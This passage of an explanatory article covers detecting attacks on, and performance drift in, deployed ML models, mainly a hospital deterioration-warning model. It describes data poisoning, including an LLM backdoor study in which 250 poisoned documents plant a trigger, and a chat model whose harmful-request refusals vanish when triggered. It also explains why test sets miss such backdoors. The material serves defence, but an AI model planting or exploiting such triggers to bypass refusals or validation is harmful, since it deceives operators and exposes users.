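| Backdoor | Plants behaviour that appears only with a trigger | No, because the stored cases lack the trigger | Only where someone has used the trigger |
| Manipulated inputs (evasion) | Alters inputs at the time of use | No, because the model is unchanged | Yes, if someone finds the correct answers |
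| Tampering with the deployed model | Edits or replaces the model file | Yes, if the change affects any stored case | Depends on what the attacker wanted |

The timing of an attack matters as much as its type. If someone corrupted the hospital's training data before the hospital recorded its baseline, the baseline includes the damage, and live performance may match it for years. Availability poisoning would still lead to a poor test score, but the hospital would probably blame a weak model rather than an attack.

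### Attacks that make the model worse overall

Vassilev and colleagues write that availability poisoning usually lowers standard metrics such as accuracy, precision and AUC enough to be detected. This is nearly true by definition, since an attack that makes a system unusable has to cause many errors. They add that finding the damage during testing or use may be less desirable than preventing it during training. By then, developers have to rebuild the model, and users may already have received bad predictions.

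The operator also has to monitor the right metric. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns from labelled email. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on everyone's incoming mail, so an outsider can get messages into the training data by sending them. Their poisoned messages trained the filter to associate ordinary words with spam. Adding 101 of them to 10,000 training emails made the filter misclassify so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it. But the attack barely affected how the filter treated actual spam, so an operator who tracked only the share of spam caught would not have noticed it.

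The attack was easier to find in the training data than the 1% figure suggests, because the poisoned messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as much text as all the original mail.

Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, report much larger falls in accuracy. They poisoned the cat and dog classes of CIFAR-10 by swapping 500 images between categories and changing 5% of labels, and the accuracy of an image classifier trained on the data fell from 92.3% to 65.1%. When they flipped 5% of the labels in a set of one million insurance claims, a fraud model's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 74.5%. Either fall would set off an alarm at once, because the hospital's three-sigma limit is 3.3 points below its baseline even with only 500 cases per window.

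These figures are hard to reconcile with the described attack, however. Cats and dogs make up 20% of the test images, so damage confined to those two classes could have lowered accuracy by at most 20 points. At least 7.2 of the 27.2 points must therefore come from classes that weren't poisoned, and the paper doesn't explain how. The fraud results have a similar problem. The model's sensitivity fell from 88% to 47%, and its false-positive rate rose from 0.5% to 2.8%. Together with the accuracy figures, these rates imply that 20% of the claims were fraudulent before the attack and 45% after it. Flipping 5% of the labels can't change the share of fraudulent claims that much.

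Kure and colleagues also describe poisoning the insurance data before splitting it into training and test sets. If they scored the poisoned model on those altered test labels, a perfect model would have appeared only 95% accurate. That would explain some, but not most, of the fall.

Even if the figures were sound, the experiment would resemble only some real attacks. Its attacker can edit stored labels, which usually takes an insider or a break-in, and doesn't try to hide the damage. A vandal or a competitor might do this, but a fraudster would rather have a model that performs well on everyone else's claims. Vassilev and colleagues also note that an attacker who flips labels may have to poison a large share of the samples to degrade a whole model. The experiment illustrates that crude sabotage is visible, but it is poor evidence of how much damage 5% of bad labels would do.

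### Attacks on a few chosen cases

Targeted poisoning can succeed without noticeably changing the overall score. In a second experiment, Nelson and colleagues tried to stop a user from receiving one specific email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. A well-informed attacker could keep the email out of the inbox 90% of the time. Losing one message among thousands hardly affects accuracy, and a recipient who never sees the message can't report the mistake.

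The operator has a better chance of detecting an attack that targets a group. Suppose an attack lowers the hospital model's accuracy from 93.5% to 50% for patients with a rare kidney disease, who make up 2% of all patients. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.87 points, to about 92.6%. With windows of 5,000 patients, overall accuracy would cross the control limit in about a third of windows. But each window also includes about 100 patients with the disease, enough to make a fall from 93.5% to 50% unmistakable. The hospital would detect this fall in the first window if it had recorded a separate baseline for the group.

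But an operator can't track every possible group, and an attacker may choose one nobody has thought of. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against.

### Backdoors and the 250 documents

Vassilev and colleagues trace backdoor poisoning to 2017, when researchers showed that an image classifier could learn to give any image with a small patch a label chosen by the attacker. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings to trigger backdoors in face recognition systems.

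If a share q of inputs contains the trigger, and the model behaves normally on all the others, the backdoor can change accuracy by at most q. Suppose the trigger appears in one patient record out of 10,000 and the model gets that patient wrong:

1 / 10,000 = 0.0001 = 0.01 percentage points

Accuracy does not fall if the model would have got that patient wrong anyway. On 10,000 patients, accuracy has a standard error of 0.25 points, which is 25 times as large as a fall of 0.01 points. To detect a fall that small in 80% of windows, the hospital would need about 90 million patients per window. Accuracy on the frozen test set would not change, because none of the stored records contains the trigger.

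In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the largest experiment on this kind of attack up to that time. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

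The researchers measured the attack's success by how much perplexity rose after the trigger. Perplexity is high when a text is an improbable sequence of words, and a rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training for every size of model, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same 250 documents worked on both. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training data. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

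Without the trigger, the models continued to write coherent text. Souly and colleagues measured the effect on other abilities in a separate model, Pythia 6.9B, using a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Scores rose slightly on four of eight standard benchmarks, fell on three and stayed the same on one. The largest change was a drop of one percentage point, from 23.0% to 22.0%, on a test of logical reasoning. That is smaller than the 1.5-point difference on the same test between the clean model's published score and the researchers' own measurement of it.

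A further experiment shows how the choice of baseline can mislead. Souly and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, additional training on 1,000 examples, either all clean or with 100 poisoned ones. The poisoned model refused every harmful request without the trigger and complied with 96% of them when the trigger was present. They then asked 100 questions from each of three benchmarks:

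| Benchmark | Original model | After clean training | After poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC Challenge (harder science) | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76% | 58% | 69% |

The scores fell in both cases, partly because the added examples contained no multiple-choice questions and the models had trouble answering with a single letter. If an operator had used the original model as the baseline, both new models would have set off an alarm. With the cleanly trained model as the baseline, the backdoored model would have looked like an improvement.

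Guessing the trigger is not much easier than finding it from the scores. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled the trigger, the poisoned Llama model still behaved normally 93% of the time. A tester using such a phrase might need a dozen or more attempts to see abnormal behavior.

The study is weaker evidence about how dangerous such an attack would be in practice. Souly and colleagues did not show that a backdoor planted in the initial training text survives the later training that turns a language model into a safe assistant. In their simplified version of that training, the Pythia backdoor almost disappeared. Anthropic describes the gibberish behaviour as low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. These reservations do not make benchmark scores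 any better at detecting a backdoor that does survive.

### Manipulated inputs and tampered models

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input and not the model, so the frozen test set gives the same result. The operator has to rely on live cases, but the ground truth tends to be missing for exactly the attempts that succeeded. The face recognition service ID.me, which US state agencies used to verify applicants for unemployment benefits, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, according to Vassilev and colleagues. That figure leaves out any fraudster who got through unnoticed, because the system counts each one as a correct acceptance until someone discovers the fraud.

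Vassilev and colleagues also cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that sent cases it was unsure about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered, mostly with simple image edits. An altered page that the detector confidently accepted would never have reached the analysts. To estimate how many altered pages get through, the operator has to label a random sample that includes confident answers. The operator can also add altered inputs to the test set, but this measures resistance only to alterations someone thought of. Detecting manipulated inputs appears to be as hard as building a model that withstands them.

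Rerunning the frozen test set can reveal tampering with the deployed model, because the results should match the recorded ones exactly unless the model has had an approved update or has built-in randomness. The hospital should compare the results patient by patient, because the totals can hide a change. If an edited model corrects 20 earlier mistakes and makes 20 new ones on other patients, accuracy is still 93.5%, but the results for 40 patients have changed. Even this comparison can miss a backdoor that doesn't change the result for any stored case.

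A file integrity check closes most of that gap. The hospital computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the approved model file, and stores it separately. Before each start, the system computes the hash again and loads the file only if the two hashes match. In practice, any edit to the file changes the hash, whether or not it affects a prediction. The check should also cover the code that prepares the inputs and the file that contains the warning threshold, since someone who can raise the threshold doesn't need to change the model. But a matching hash shows only that the file is the one the hospital approved, so the check can't detect a backdoor that was already in the model when the supplier delivered it.

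### Continuous validation

OWASP, a software security non-profit, recommends the baseline comparison under the name "continuous validation" in *General controls*, part of its guide to AI security. This means testing the model on a suitable test set after every round of training, before every release and, where the remaining risk calls for it, periodically during use. The metrics should fit the system's purpose and can include unwanted bias as well as correctness.

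The control is meant to find permanent changes in behaviour, such as those caused by data poisoning or tampering with the model, along with ordinary faults and drift. A test before release can prevent any exposure to poisoning that happened during development. Poisoning during operation may go unnoticed until the next test. If the hospital runs its frozen test set every Monday, a tampered model will be in use for three and a half days on average before the next test.

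OWASP's list of responses to a fall in performance includes returning to an earlier version and shutting the system down, but also milder options. The operator may keep the system running as it is if the fall is temporary and within acceptable bounds, restrict it to low-risk tasks, or have people check high-risk outputs.

According to OWASP, continuous validation is typically unsuitable for finding backdoors, because test sets don't normally contain the trigger and attackers often design backdoors to pass validation. OWASP's claim that continuous validation detects data poisoning therefore holds only for poisoning that changes the answers on the test cases. OWASP also says it is not a strong defence against evasion.

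The comparison is also unreliable if an attacker can change the test set. Suppose someone damages the hospital's model so that its accuracy falls to 91.5%, and also changes the recorded outcomes of 200 misclassified patients to match the model's answers. Measured accuracy then stays at 93.5%. Falsified outcomes can also make an undamaged model look faulty and lead the hospital to replace it unnecessarily. OWASP recommends storing test data apart from the training data and the model, so that one break-in doesn't expose all of them. The hospital can also keep a hash of the test set and give different people access to the model and to the test records.

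### Checking new data before training

A model that never learns from live data can't be poisoned by it. All the publicly documented poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe involved systems that kept learning after release. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, less than 24 hours after users began to influence what it learned. Spammers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone submitted altered samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal to make it misclassify a family of ransomware.

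Regular retraining also lets an attacker add a little poisoned data each month, causing a slow decline that a rolling baseline misses but that shows up against a fixed one. Vassilev and colleagues mention a similar risk for systems that detect attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these systems on recent sensor data because the plant's normal behaviour changes, and an attacker who influences those data can train the detector to treat signs of a later attack as normal.

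Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), that makes the baseline comparison before new data enter the training set. In outline:

1. Train a model on a small sample of existing cases.
2. Train it again with the new case added.
3. Score both versions on the same labelled test cases.
4. Repeat this with other samples, and leave the new case out if it lowers performance too much.

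(The NIST taxonomy expands the abbreviation as "Region of Non-Interest", but it means the same method.)

Nelson and colleagues used only 20 training emails and 50 test emails, with five repetitions. The small training sample makes the effect of a single message easier to see. One email added to 20 is almost 5% of the training data, while one added to 10,000 is about 0.01% and would rarely change a single prediction. But with 50 test emails, each changed answer moves accuracy by two percentage points, so one trial could easily mislead, and averaging several helps. They report that the defence significantly reduced the effect of the indiscriminate attack on the spam filter.

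RONI rejects only data that cause errors on the test cases, so it misses the same attacks as the frozen test set. A poisoned record that plants a backdoor or affects a single future email causes no such errors and passes. Many records may also be harmful together even though each has too small an effect to be rejected. RONI can also reject honest data. When the hospital opens its cardiac ward, the first heart patients' records may lower the score on a test set that has no heart patients, even though the model needs to learn from them.

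Computing time is another limit. With five repetitions, each new case requires ten training runs, which is feasible for a spam filter with 20 emails but not for a language model with billions of documents. The hospital could test a whole month of records at once by comparing a model trained with them to one trained without them. This would detect a badly corrupted month but could miss one with only a few bad records.

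### Data provenance and trigger searches

Data provenance is a record of where each training case came from, who labelled it and who has changed it since. It helps whether or not an attack affects the score. If the hospital learns that a data supplier has had a break-in, it can find that supplier's records, remove them and retrain. But a known source isn't always safe. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one common training set for language models. That is far more than the 0.00016% in their own experiment.

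Developers can also search the training data for outliers. Vassilev and colleagues report that this works better when a fairly large share of the data is poisoned and less well against stealthy attacks. An attacker who poisons more of the data for a stronger effect therefore runs a greater risk of discovery.

A trigger search examines the finished model instead. One approach is to look for a pattern that, when added to many different test inputs, reliably makes the model give the same wrong answer. Another is to train a second model to distinguish clean models from ones with backdoors, which can require thousands of example models. Most of these methods were built for image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern. They may miss a trigger that changes with the input, so a clean result makes a backdoor less likely but doesn't rule it out.

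A suspicious result doesn't prove that there is a backdoor either. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural feature of the data. Suppose a search finds that the hospital's model gives a low risk score to every patient whose record contains a certain device code. Someone may have planted the code as a trigger, or the hospital may use that device only for patients who are nearly ready to go home. To find out, staff have to trace the training records with that code back to their source and check them against the patients' files.

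## When the score moves, how can the cause be found?

The hospital can narrow down the cause of an alarm by checking which of its two scores has fallen, the one on the frozen test set or the one on live cases. The result determines where staff should look first.

| Frozen test set | Live performance | Suspect first | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | Falls | New kinds of patients, changed treatment, a faulty data feed, or a change in how staff record outcomes | An attack through the inputs, or a fault in the model that affects no stored case |
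| Falls | Falls | The model file, its software, or tampering with either | A second, unrelated problem in the live data |
| Falls | As before | The test procedure | A real fault that has not yet reached the live results |

When only live performance falls, a change in labelling is easy to overlook because it can happen without any change in the patients or the model. In 2016, international guidelines replaced a definition of sepsis based on signs of inflammation with one based on organ dysfunction. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* points out that this changed the ground truth, and that models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one.

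If the frozen score falls by two points and live accuracy by six, a software fault may explain only part of the live drop. It may also explain all of it, since the same fault can cause more errors on harder cases. The hospital can find out which by repairing the software and rerunning the logged live cases.

When only the frozen test score falls, the cause is often a fault in the test, such as an edited record or a script that still uses last year's warning threshold. A damaged model can produce the same pattern, because live outcomes arrive weeks late. If someone damaged the model on Monday, the frozen test can show it that day, while the latest live score still covers patients from before the damage. The hospital should therefore check the hash of the model file before concluding that the test is at fault.

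### Changing one part at a time

Staff can test a suspected cause by swapping one part of the system and leaving the rest unchanged. They can run the archived, approved software on recent live cases. If it does better than the deployed version, the fault is in the deployed version. To check the data feed, they can enter a few stored patient records at its start, marked as tests, and compare the values that reach the model with the stored ones. To check the labelling, today's staff can classify 200 stored cases again without seeing the old outcomes. If their labels differ from the old ones in 30 cases, the live score and the baseline measure different things.

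*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a similar check on a model used in Scotland. Its developers could not take the trained model out of a secure environment because it might have leaked patient information, so they had to rebuild it elsewhere. They first reproduced the processing of the raw data until every input matched exactly, then retrained the model and compared its AUC and calibration with the original results. Because the inputs matched, they could have ruled out data processing as the cause if the rebuilt model had done worse.

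A record of what has stayed the same also helps rule out possible causes. *Validation is not enough* covers four clinical AI systems over 18 to 24 months, during which the models, input definitions and decision thresholds did not change. It therefore attributes changes in the systems' behaviour to the conditions of use. That inference depends on complete records. They might omit an automatic update to a software library or an intruder's edit, either of which could change the result on a frozen test set.

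The evidence needed to identify the cause often lies outside the model's data. Leest and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop, which sets off a drift alert. If a marketing campaign for older shoppers has skewed the traffic for a few days, the engineer should wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger people shop, the model needs retraining. If someone has changed the data format without warning, the shop has to repair its data pipeline. The alert looks the same in all three cases, so the engineer needs the error logs, the age of the stored data, the marketing calendar and market news to tell them apart.

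An attack can also look like drift. Suppose loan applicants learn from an online forum which false answers raise their credit scores. The lender's model performs as before on the frozen test set, but applicants with good scores now default more often. Statistically this is concept drift, because the same recorded answers now go with different outcomes. An attack is more likely if nearly all the new errors benefit applicants, if the affected applications come through one broker, or if the records break formatting rules. Leest and colleagues include malicious poisoning among the possible causes of invalid data. A patient attacker can avoid all of these signs by spreading the false answers over many brokers and months, so a plausible innocent explanation does not rule out an attack.

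### Splitting a fall into parts

Once the hospital knows the outcomes of some live cases, it can estimate how much of a fall comes from different inputs and how much from a changed relation between inputs and correct answers. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method for this. They compare error rates on a shared distribution, an artificial mix of cases that gives most weight to kinds that are common in both periods. If a kind of case x has share p(x) in the baseline data and q(x) in the live data, its weight in the shared mix is proportional to

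p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

In this example, the hospital has opened a cardiac ward and sorts its patients into three kinds:

| | Routine | Complex | Cardiac | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of baseline patients | 60% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Share of live patients | 30% | 40% | 30% | 100% |
| Share of the shared mix | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Baseline error rate | 2.5% | 12.5% | Unknown | 6.5% |
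| Live error rate | 3.5% | 15.5% | 17.5% | 12.5% |

Accuracy has fallen from 93.5% to 87.5%. On the shared mix, the baseline error rate is 7.5% and the live error rate is 9.5%, so the six-point rise in errors splits into

(7.5 − 6.5) + (9.5 − 7.5) + (12.5 − 9.5) = 1 + 2 + 3

One point of the drop comes from a harder mix of familiar patients. Two points come from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, since the model now makes more mistakes on the same kinds of patients. The other three come from patients who were rare or absent before, in this case the cardiac patients. Cai and colleagues caution that the boundary between the first and third parts, which both come from changes in the inputs, is somewhat arbitrary.

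The parts call for different remedies. If familiar but harder cases have become more common, developers can give them more weight in the existing training data. If the patients are unfamiliar, the hospital has to collect new records. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, developers may need new labels for all kinds of patients, or an input that the model lacks.

The comparison requires overlap, which means the two periods must share some kinds of cases. The hospital has no baseline error rate for cardiac patients, so it cannot tell whether the relation between their records and their outcomes has changed. If every live patient were of a kind absent from the baseline, the hospital could not estimate the effect of a changed relation at all.

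Real records have too many inputs for a table like this one, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to distinguish baseline records from live ones. With equal numbers of each, a record's weight is the classifier's estimated probability that the record came from the other group. Records that the classifier can easily place in one period therefore get little weight. A routine baseline patient would get a weight of one third and a complex one a weight of one half, which turns the 60:40 baseline mix into the 50:50 shared mix.

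This takes fewer labels than training a new model, but still a good many. With 500 labelled live patients, the two-point estimate for the changed relation would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it could easily be noise. With 5,000, the standard error would be about half a point.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on US census data, using shifts with known causes. They trained a model in West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs, without using education as an input. It was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed a substantial part of the drop to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment, and adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another experiment, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, and it was 66% accurate on the general population.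 The method correctly attributed the drop to people unlike those in the training data, and a model trained on all ages reached 73%. When young people were included in the training data but over-represented, reweighting alone raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

The method describes a shift in the data, but several causes can produce the same shift. In the employment example, the relation changed only because the model lacked an input. In the hospital, a monitor that sends blood pressure in kilopascals instead of millimetres of mercury turns a reading of 120 into 16. These records look like they come from an unfamiliar kind of patient, but collecting more of them wouldn't correct the units. If the monitor reads ten millimetres of mercury too low, the values look ordinary and the errors appear as a changed relation.

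### When warnings change the outcomes

A model can also change the relation itself. Until now, the hospital's figures have assumed that nobody acted on its warnings. If nurses respond to all 1,250 warnings and their treatment prevents half of the 800 deteriorations, the results look like this:

| Per 10,000 patients | Nobody acts on the warnings | Treatment prevents half |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a warning who deteriorate | 800 | 400 |
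| Patients without a warning who deteriorate | 200 | 200 |
| Precision | 64% | 32% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 66.7% |
| Specificity | 95% | 91.0% |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 89.5% |

Every metric has fallen, although the model identifies the same patients as before and 400 of them have avoided harm. This is a feedback effect, in which the model appears worse as the nurses respond better. If treatment prevented 90% of the deteriorations, precision would be only 6.4%.

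The two comparisons can't distinguish this success from drift, because in both cases the frozen test set scores as before and live performance falls. Adjusting for prevalence doesn't solve the problem either. With 6% of patients deteriorating and the original sensitivity and specificity, the hospital would expect a precision of about 51%, so 32% would still look like a fault. The 850 apparent false alarms were for 400 patients whom treatment saved and 450 who were never going to deteriorate, and the two groups can't be told apart by their outcomes.

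The hospital can at least record who received a warning and what staff did next. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Akhil Vaid of the Icahn School of Medicine recommends that health systems promptly start tracking the people affected by predictions. If precision has fallen only among patients who were treated promptly, feedback is a likely cause. If it has fallen just as much among untreated patients, the hospital should look for another cause. The comparison is imperfect because nurses may respond fastest to the sickest patients.

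### Harm behind a good score

A steady or rising score does not prove that a model is helping patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the centre decides to treat only the patients with the longest predicted survival. Its model predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit.

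In an invented example, the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, of whom 60 survive six months with or without treatment, and 100 with fast-growing tumours, of whom 40 survive six months with treatment and 20 without. When the centre treats everyone, the model's AUC is 0.60. The new policy raises it to 0.71, so a monitor of AUC would record an improvement even though 20 more patients have died.

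Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if a group of patients does worse than under the old policy. They prove that a model can be both. In a simplified setting, whether a change in AUC means harm depends on what the model predicts and whom the hospital treated before:

| The model predicts | Who is treated now | Who was treated before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
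|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bad outcome | High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| A bad outcome | High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| A good outcome | Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| A good outcome | Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The hospital's warning system comes closest to the first row, where a fall in AUC is good news. But the proof assumes that the model has a single yes-or-no input, that the old policy treated everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients has not changed. Few hospitals meet these conditions, so the table is more useful as a warning against reading AUC naively than as a way to judge a particular model. In numerical experiments, Van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful models without extreme treatment effects, sometimes with an AUC more than 0.1 higher than before.

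They also prove that, in their setting, a model that is perfectly calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. If patients with a predicted risk of 64% still deteriorate 64% of the time after nurses start using the model, then either the nurses have not changed what they do or the change has made no difference. The model could still be useful for other purposes, such as planning how many beds the hospital will need.

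*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an example in which a self-fulfilling prediction also hides later progress. Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide who receives ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, and refuses it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the model puts stem-cell transplant patients in that group, their survival may worsen because they no longer receive ECMO. If the technology later improves enough to save many of them, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer uses ECMO on these patients.

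To learn whether a model helps, the hospital has to measure patient outcomes. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that other changes and long-term trends can distort comparisons of outcomes before and after deployment. So can regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad period to be followed by a more ordinary one. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which caregivers are randomly assigned to see the predictions or not. Such trials are still rare, but they measure the model's effect by comparing average outcomes between the two groups' patients.

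### Monitoring the patients whom nobody treated

Scoring only untreated patients avoids the feedback effect, since treatment cannot have altered their outcomes, but without further adjustment it can badly underestimate the model's sensitivity. If nurses treat every patient with a warning, the untreated patients are the 8,750 without one. The model warned about none of the 200 among them who deteriorated, so its measured sensitivity is zero.

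*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann et al., 2022) shows that the approach can work if the hospital monitors calibration instead, checking, for example, whether about 30% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% deteriorate. The proportion of high-risk patients in the untreated group no longer matters, because the hospital compares patients only with others who have the same prediction.

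This is valid under either of two assumptions. One is that treated and untreated patients with the same prediction would have done equally well without treatment. This assumption fails if doctors use information the model lacks, such as how ill a patient looks, to pick out and treat the sicker patients. The other is that any bias from such choices stays constant. For example, 30% of all patients with a certain score might deteriorate without treatment, but only 24% of those whom doctors leave untreated. If the rate among untreated patients later rises to 34%, the rate for all patients must have risen to 40%, and the hospital can detect the ten-point change without knowing the true level. But if doctors also become better at picking out the sicker patients, the bias might grow from six points to twelve, and the hospital would see a rise of only four points. In a simulation of the worst case,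 where the doctors' behaviour changed at the same moment as the risk, Feng and colleagues found that the chance of detecting the change dropped by 30%.

Their method is a form of CUSUM that accumulates the gap between patients' actual outcomes and their predicted risks. It adjusts its control limits as the mix of untreated patients changes. They used it to study doctors who trust a model too much, treating nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. If the risk had changed most among high-risk patients, this excessive trust delayed the alarm considerably, because few of those patients remained untreated. If the change was equally large among low-risk patients, trust had little effect on when the alarm came.

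They also applied the method to past records from the University of California, San Francisco, using a model trained on data from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery. Monitoring began in mid-December 2019. The alarm came in late 2020, and the chart suggested that the change had started in May. By then the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many people's general health. The cause could not be identified from the alarm alone, and Feng and colleagues conclude that a hospital would need a dedicated team to investigate. It could also have been a false alarm, since they had accepted a 20% chance of one.

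If doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is above a certain level, the hospital never sees what would have happened to those patients without treatment. No statistical method can recover those outcomes, so the hospital can't tell whether the predictions are still right. Feng and colleagues mention randomly withholding the model's recommendations for some patients, where this is ethical.

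### Outcomes that a decision prevents

Lenders face the same gap with the applicants they refuse. Feng and colleagues relate their problem to verification bias in medicine, which arises when doctors confirm the diagnosis for only some patients.

Suppose a lender refuses 3,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 350 of the 7,000 borrowers it accepts later default. Its records show a default rate of 5%, which looks healthy, but they cannot show whether the refusals were right:

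| | If 30% of refused applicants would default | If 10% would |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults among accepted applicants | 350 | 350 |
| Defaults avoided by refusals | 900 | 300 |
| Share of all would-be defaulters refused | 72% | 46% |
| Good customers turned away | 2,100 | 2,700 |

The lender sees only the first row, which is the same in both cases. If the lender becomes stricter, its recorded default rate will probably fall even if the model has become worse at ranking applicants. A shift that affects only the kinds of people it refuses will never change its live score.

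The most direct solution is to accept a small random sample of the applicants whom the model would refuse. If the lender accepts 200 of the 3,000 and 60 default, the 95% confidence interval for the default rate runs from about 24% to 36%, which rules out 10%. The lender would lose money on the 60 defaults, so it might restrict the experiment to small loans. It could also check whether refused applicants defaulted on loans from other companies, but those loans may have had different terms, and some applicants won't have found another lender. A hospital has less freedom to experiment because withholding treatment from high-risk patients could kill them.

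### Choosing a response

Before changing anything, the hospital should save copies of the model, software, recent inputs and logs, because a repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. If patients may be at risk in the meantime, doctors can review the warnings, or the hospital can rely on its older procedures.

Rollback, or restoring an earlier version, suits a bad update or a tampered file, either of which usually lowers the frozen result too. If the patients or their treatment have changed, the earlier version will probably do no better, and the hospital can check this by running both versions on the same recent cases. After a poisoning attack, the hospital has to restore a version from before the bad data entered the training set, which may be several updates back.

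Recalibration adjusts the risk scores without retraining the whole model. It works well when the model still ranks patients well but its scores are consistently too high or too low. If prevalence has fallen from 10% to 5%, and the patients who deteriorate and those who don't are otherwise the same as before, the odds of deterioration are about 0.47 times what they were, so a score of 50% should become 32%. But if treatment has caused the fall, recalibration is dangerous. Patients who would deteriorate without help would get lower scores, and some would no longer trigger the warning that protects them.

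Retraining is appropriate when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed and the hospital has enough reliable recent labels. Retraining without a diagnosis can build the fault into the model. A model retrained on blood pressures in the wrong unit is fitted to that unit, and then fails when someone repairs the monitor. If a clerk has been recording outcomes incorrectly, the model learns the clerk's mistakes and appears to recover, because the live labels contain the same mistakes. If an attacker caused the score to fall, the recent data may contain the attacker's records, and retraining would fit the model to them.

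Feedback effects also make retraining risky. For example, a hospital might warn nurses about patients whose predicted risk of deteriorating is above 30%. Some patients have a 50% risk without treatment and a 25% risk with it. The original model triggers warnings for these patients, nurses treat them, and a quarter deteriorate. A model retrained on these records predicts a 25% risk for similar patients, so it triggers no warnings. Nurses then don't treat them, and half deteriorate. The next round of retraining restores the warnings, but only after many patients have been harmed.

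Vaid and colleagues studied such effects in a 2023 simulation based on 130,000 critical care admissions at two US health systems. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results. A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after being retrained once. When a hospital developed a mortality model while already using one for acute kidney injury, the mortality model lost 8% to 15%. Two models in use at the same time each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. In HealthITAnalytics' *Predictive Models May Negatively Impact the Performance of Future Tools*, Vaid explains that using a model changes the relation between patient data and outcomes, and that problems arise when medical records capture the changed relation. According to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in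 ICU setting* (2023), no method of updating the models maintained performance in every case. Because the study used real patient records but simulated the responses to predictions, these wide ranges are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it would be in a given hospital.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced. This could weaken the feedback, but it leaves the model with less to learn from, especially about the high-risk patients whom doctors nearly always treat. The hospital could instead include the treatment as an input and have the model predict the risk without treatment. That again requires some comparable untreated patients.

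Retraining can improve a model's performance, but it can also make a change harder to detect. In the surgery example, Feng and colleagues also tested a model that they retrained after every ten observations, using 40% of the incoming data for retraining and 60% for monitoring. Its AUC recovered from 0.59 early in the pandemic to 0.63, and its calibration set off no alarm. In their simulations, however, retraining increased the median delay before an alarm by 80 observations after a large change. After a small change, the alarm sounded in fewer than half of the runs, often because the updates had already restored calibration. A hospital that retrains continually therefore needs to keep every version of the model and its results, or it may never learn that something had changed.

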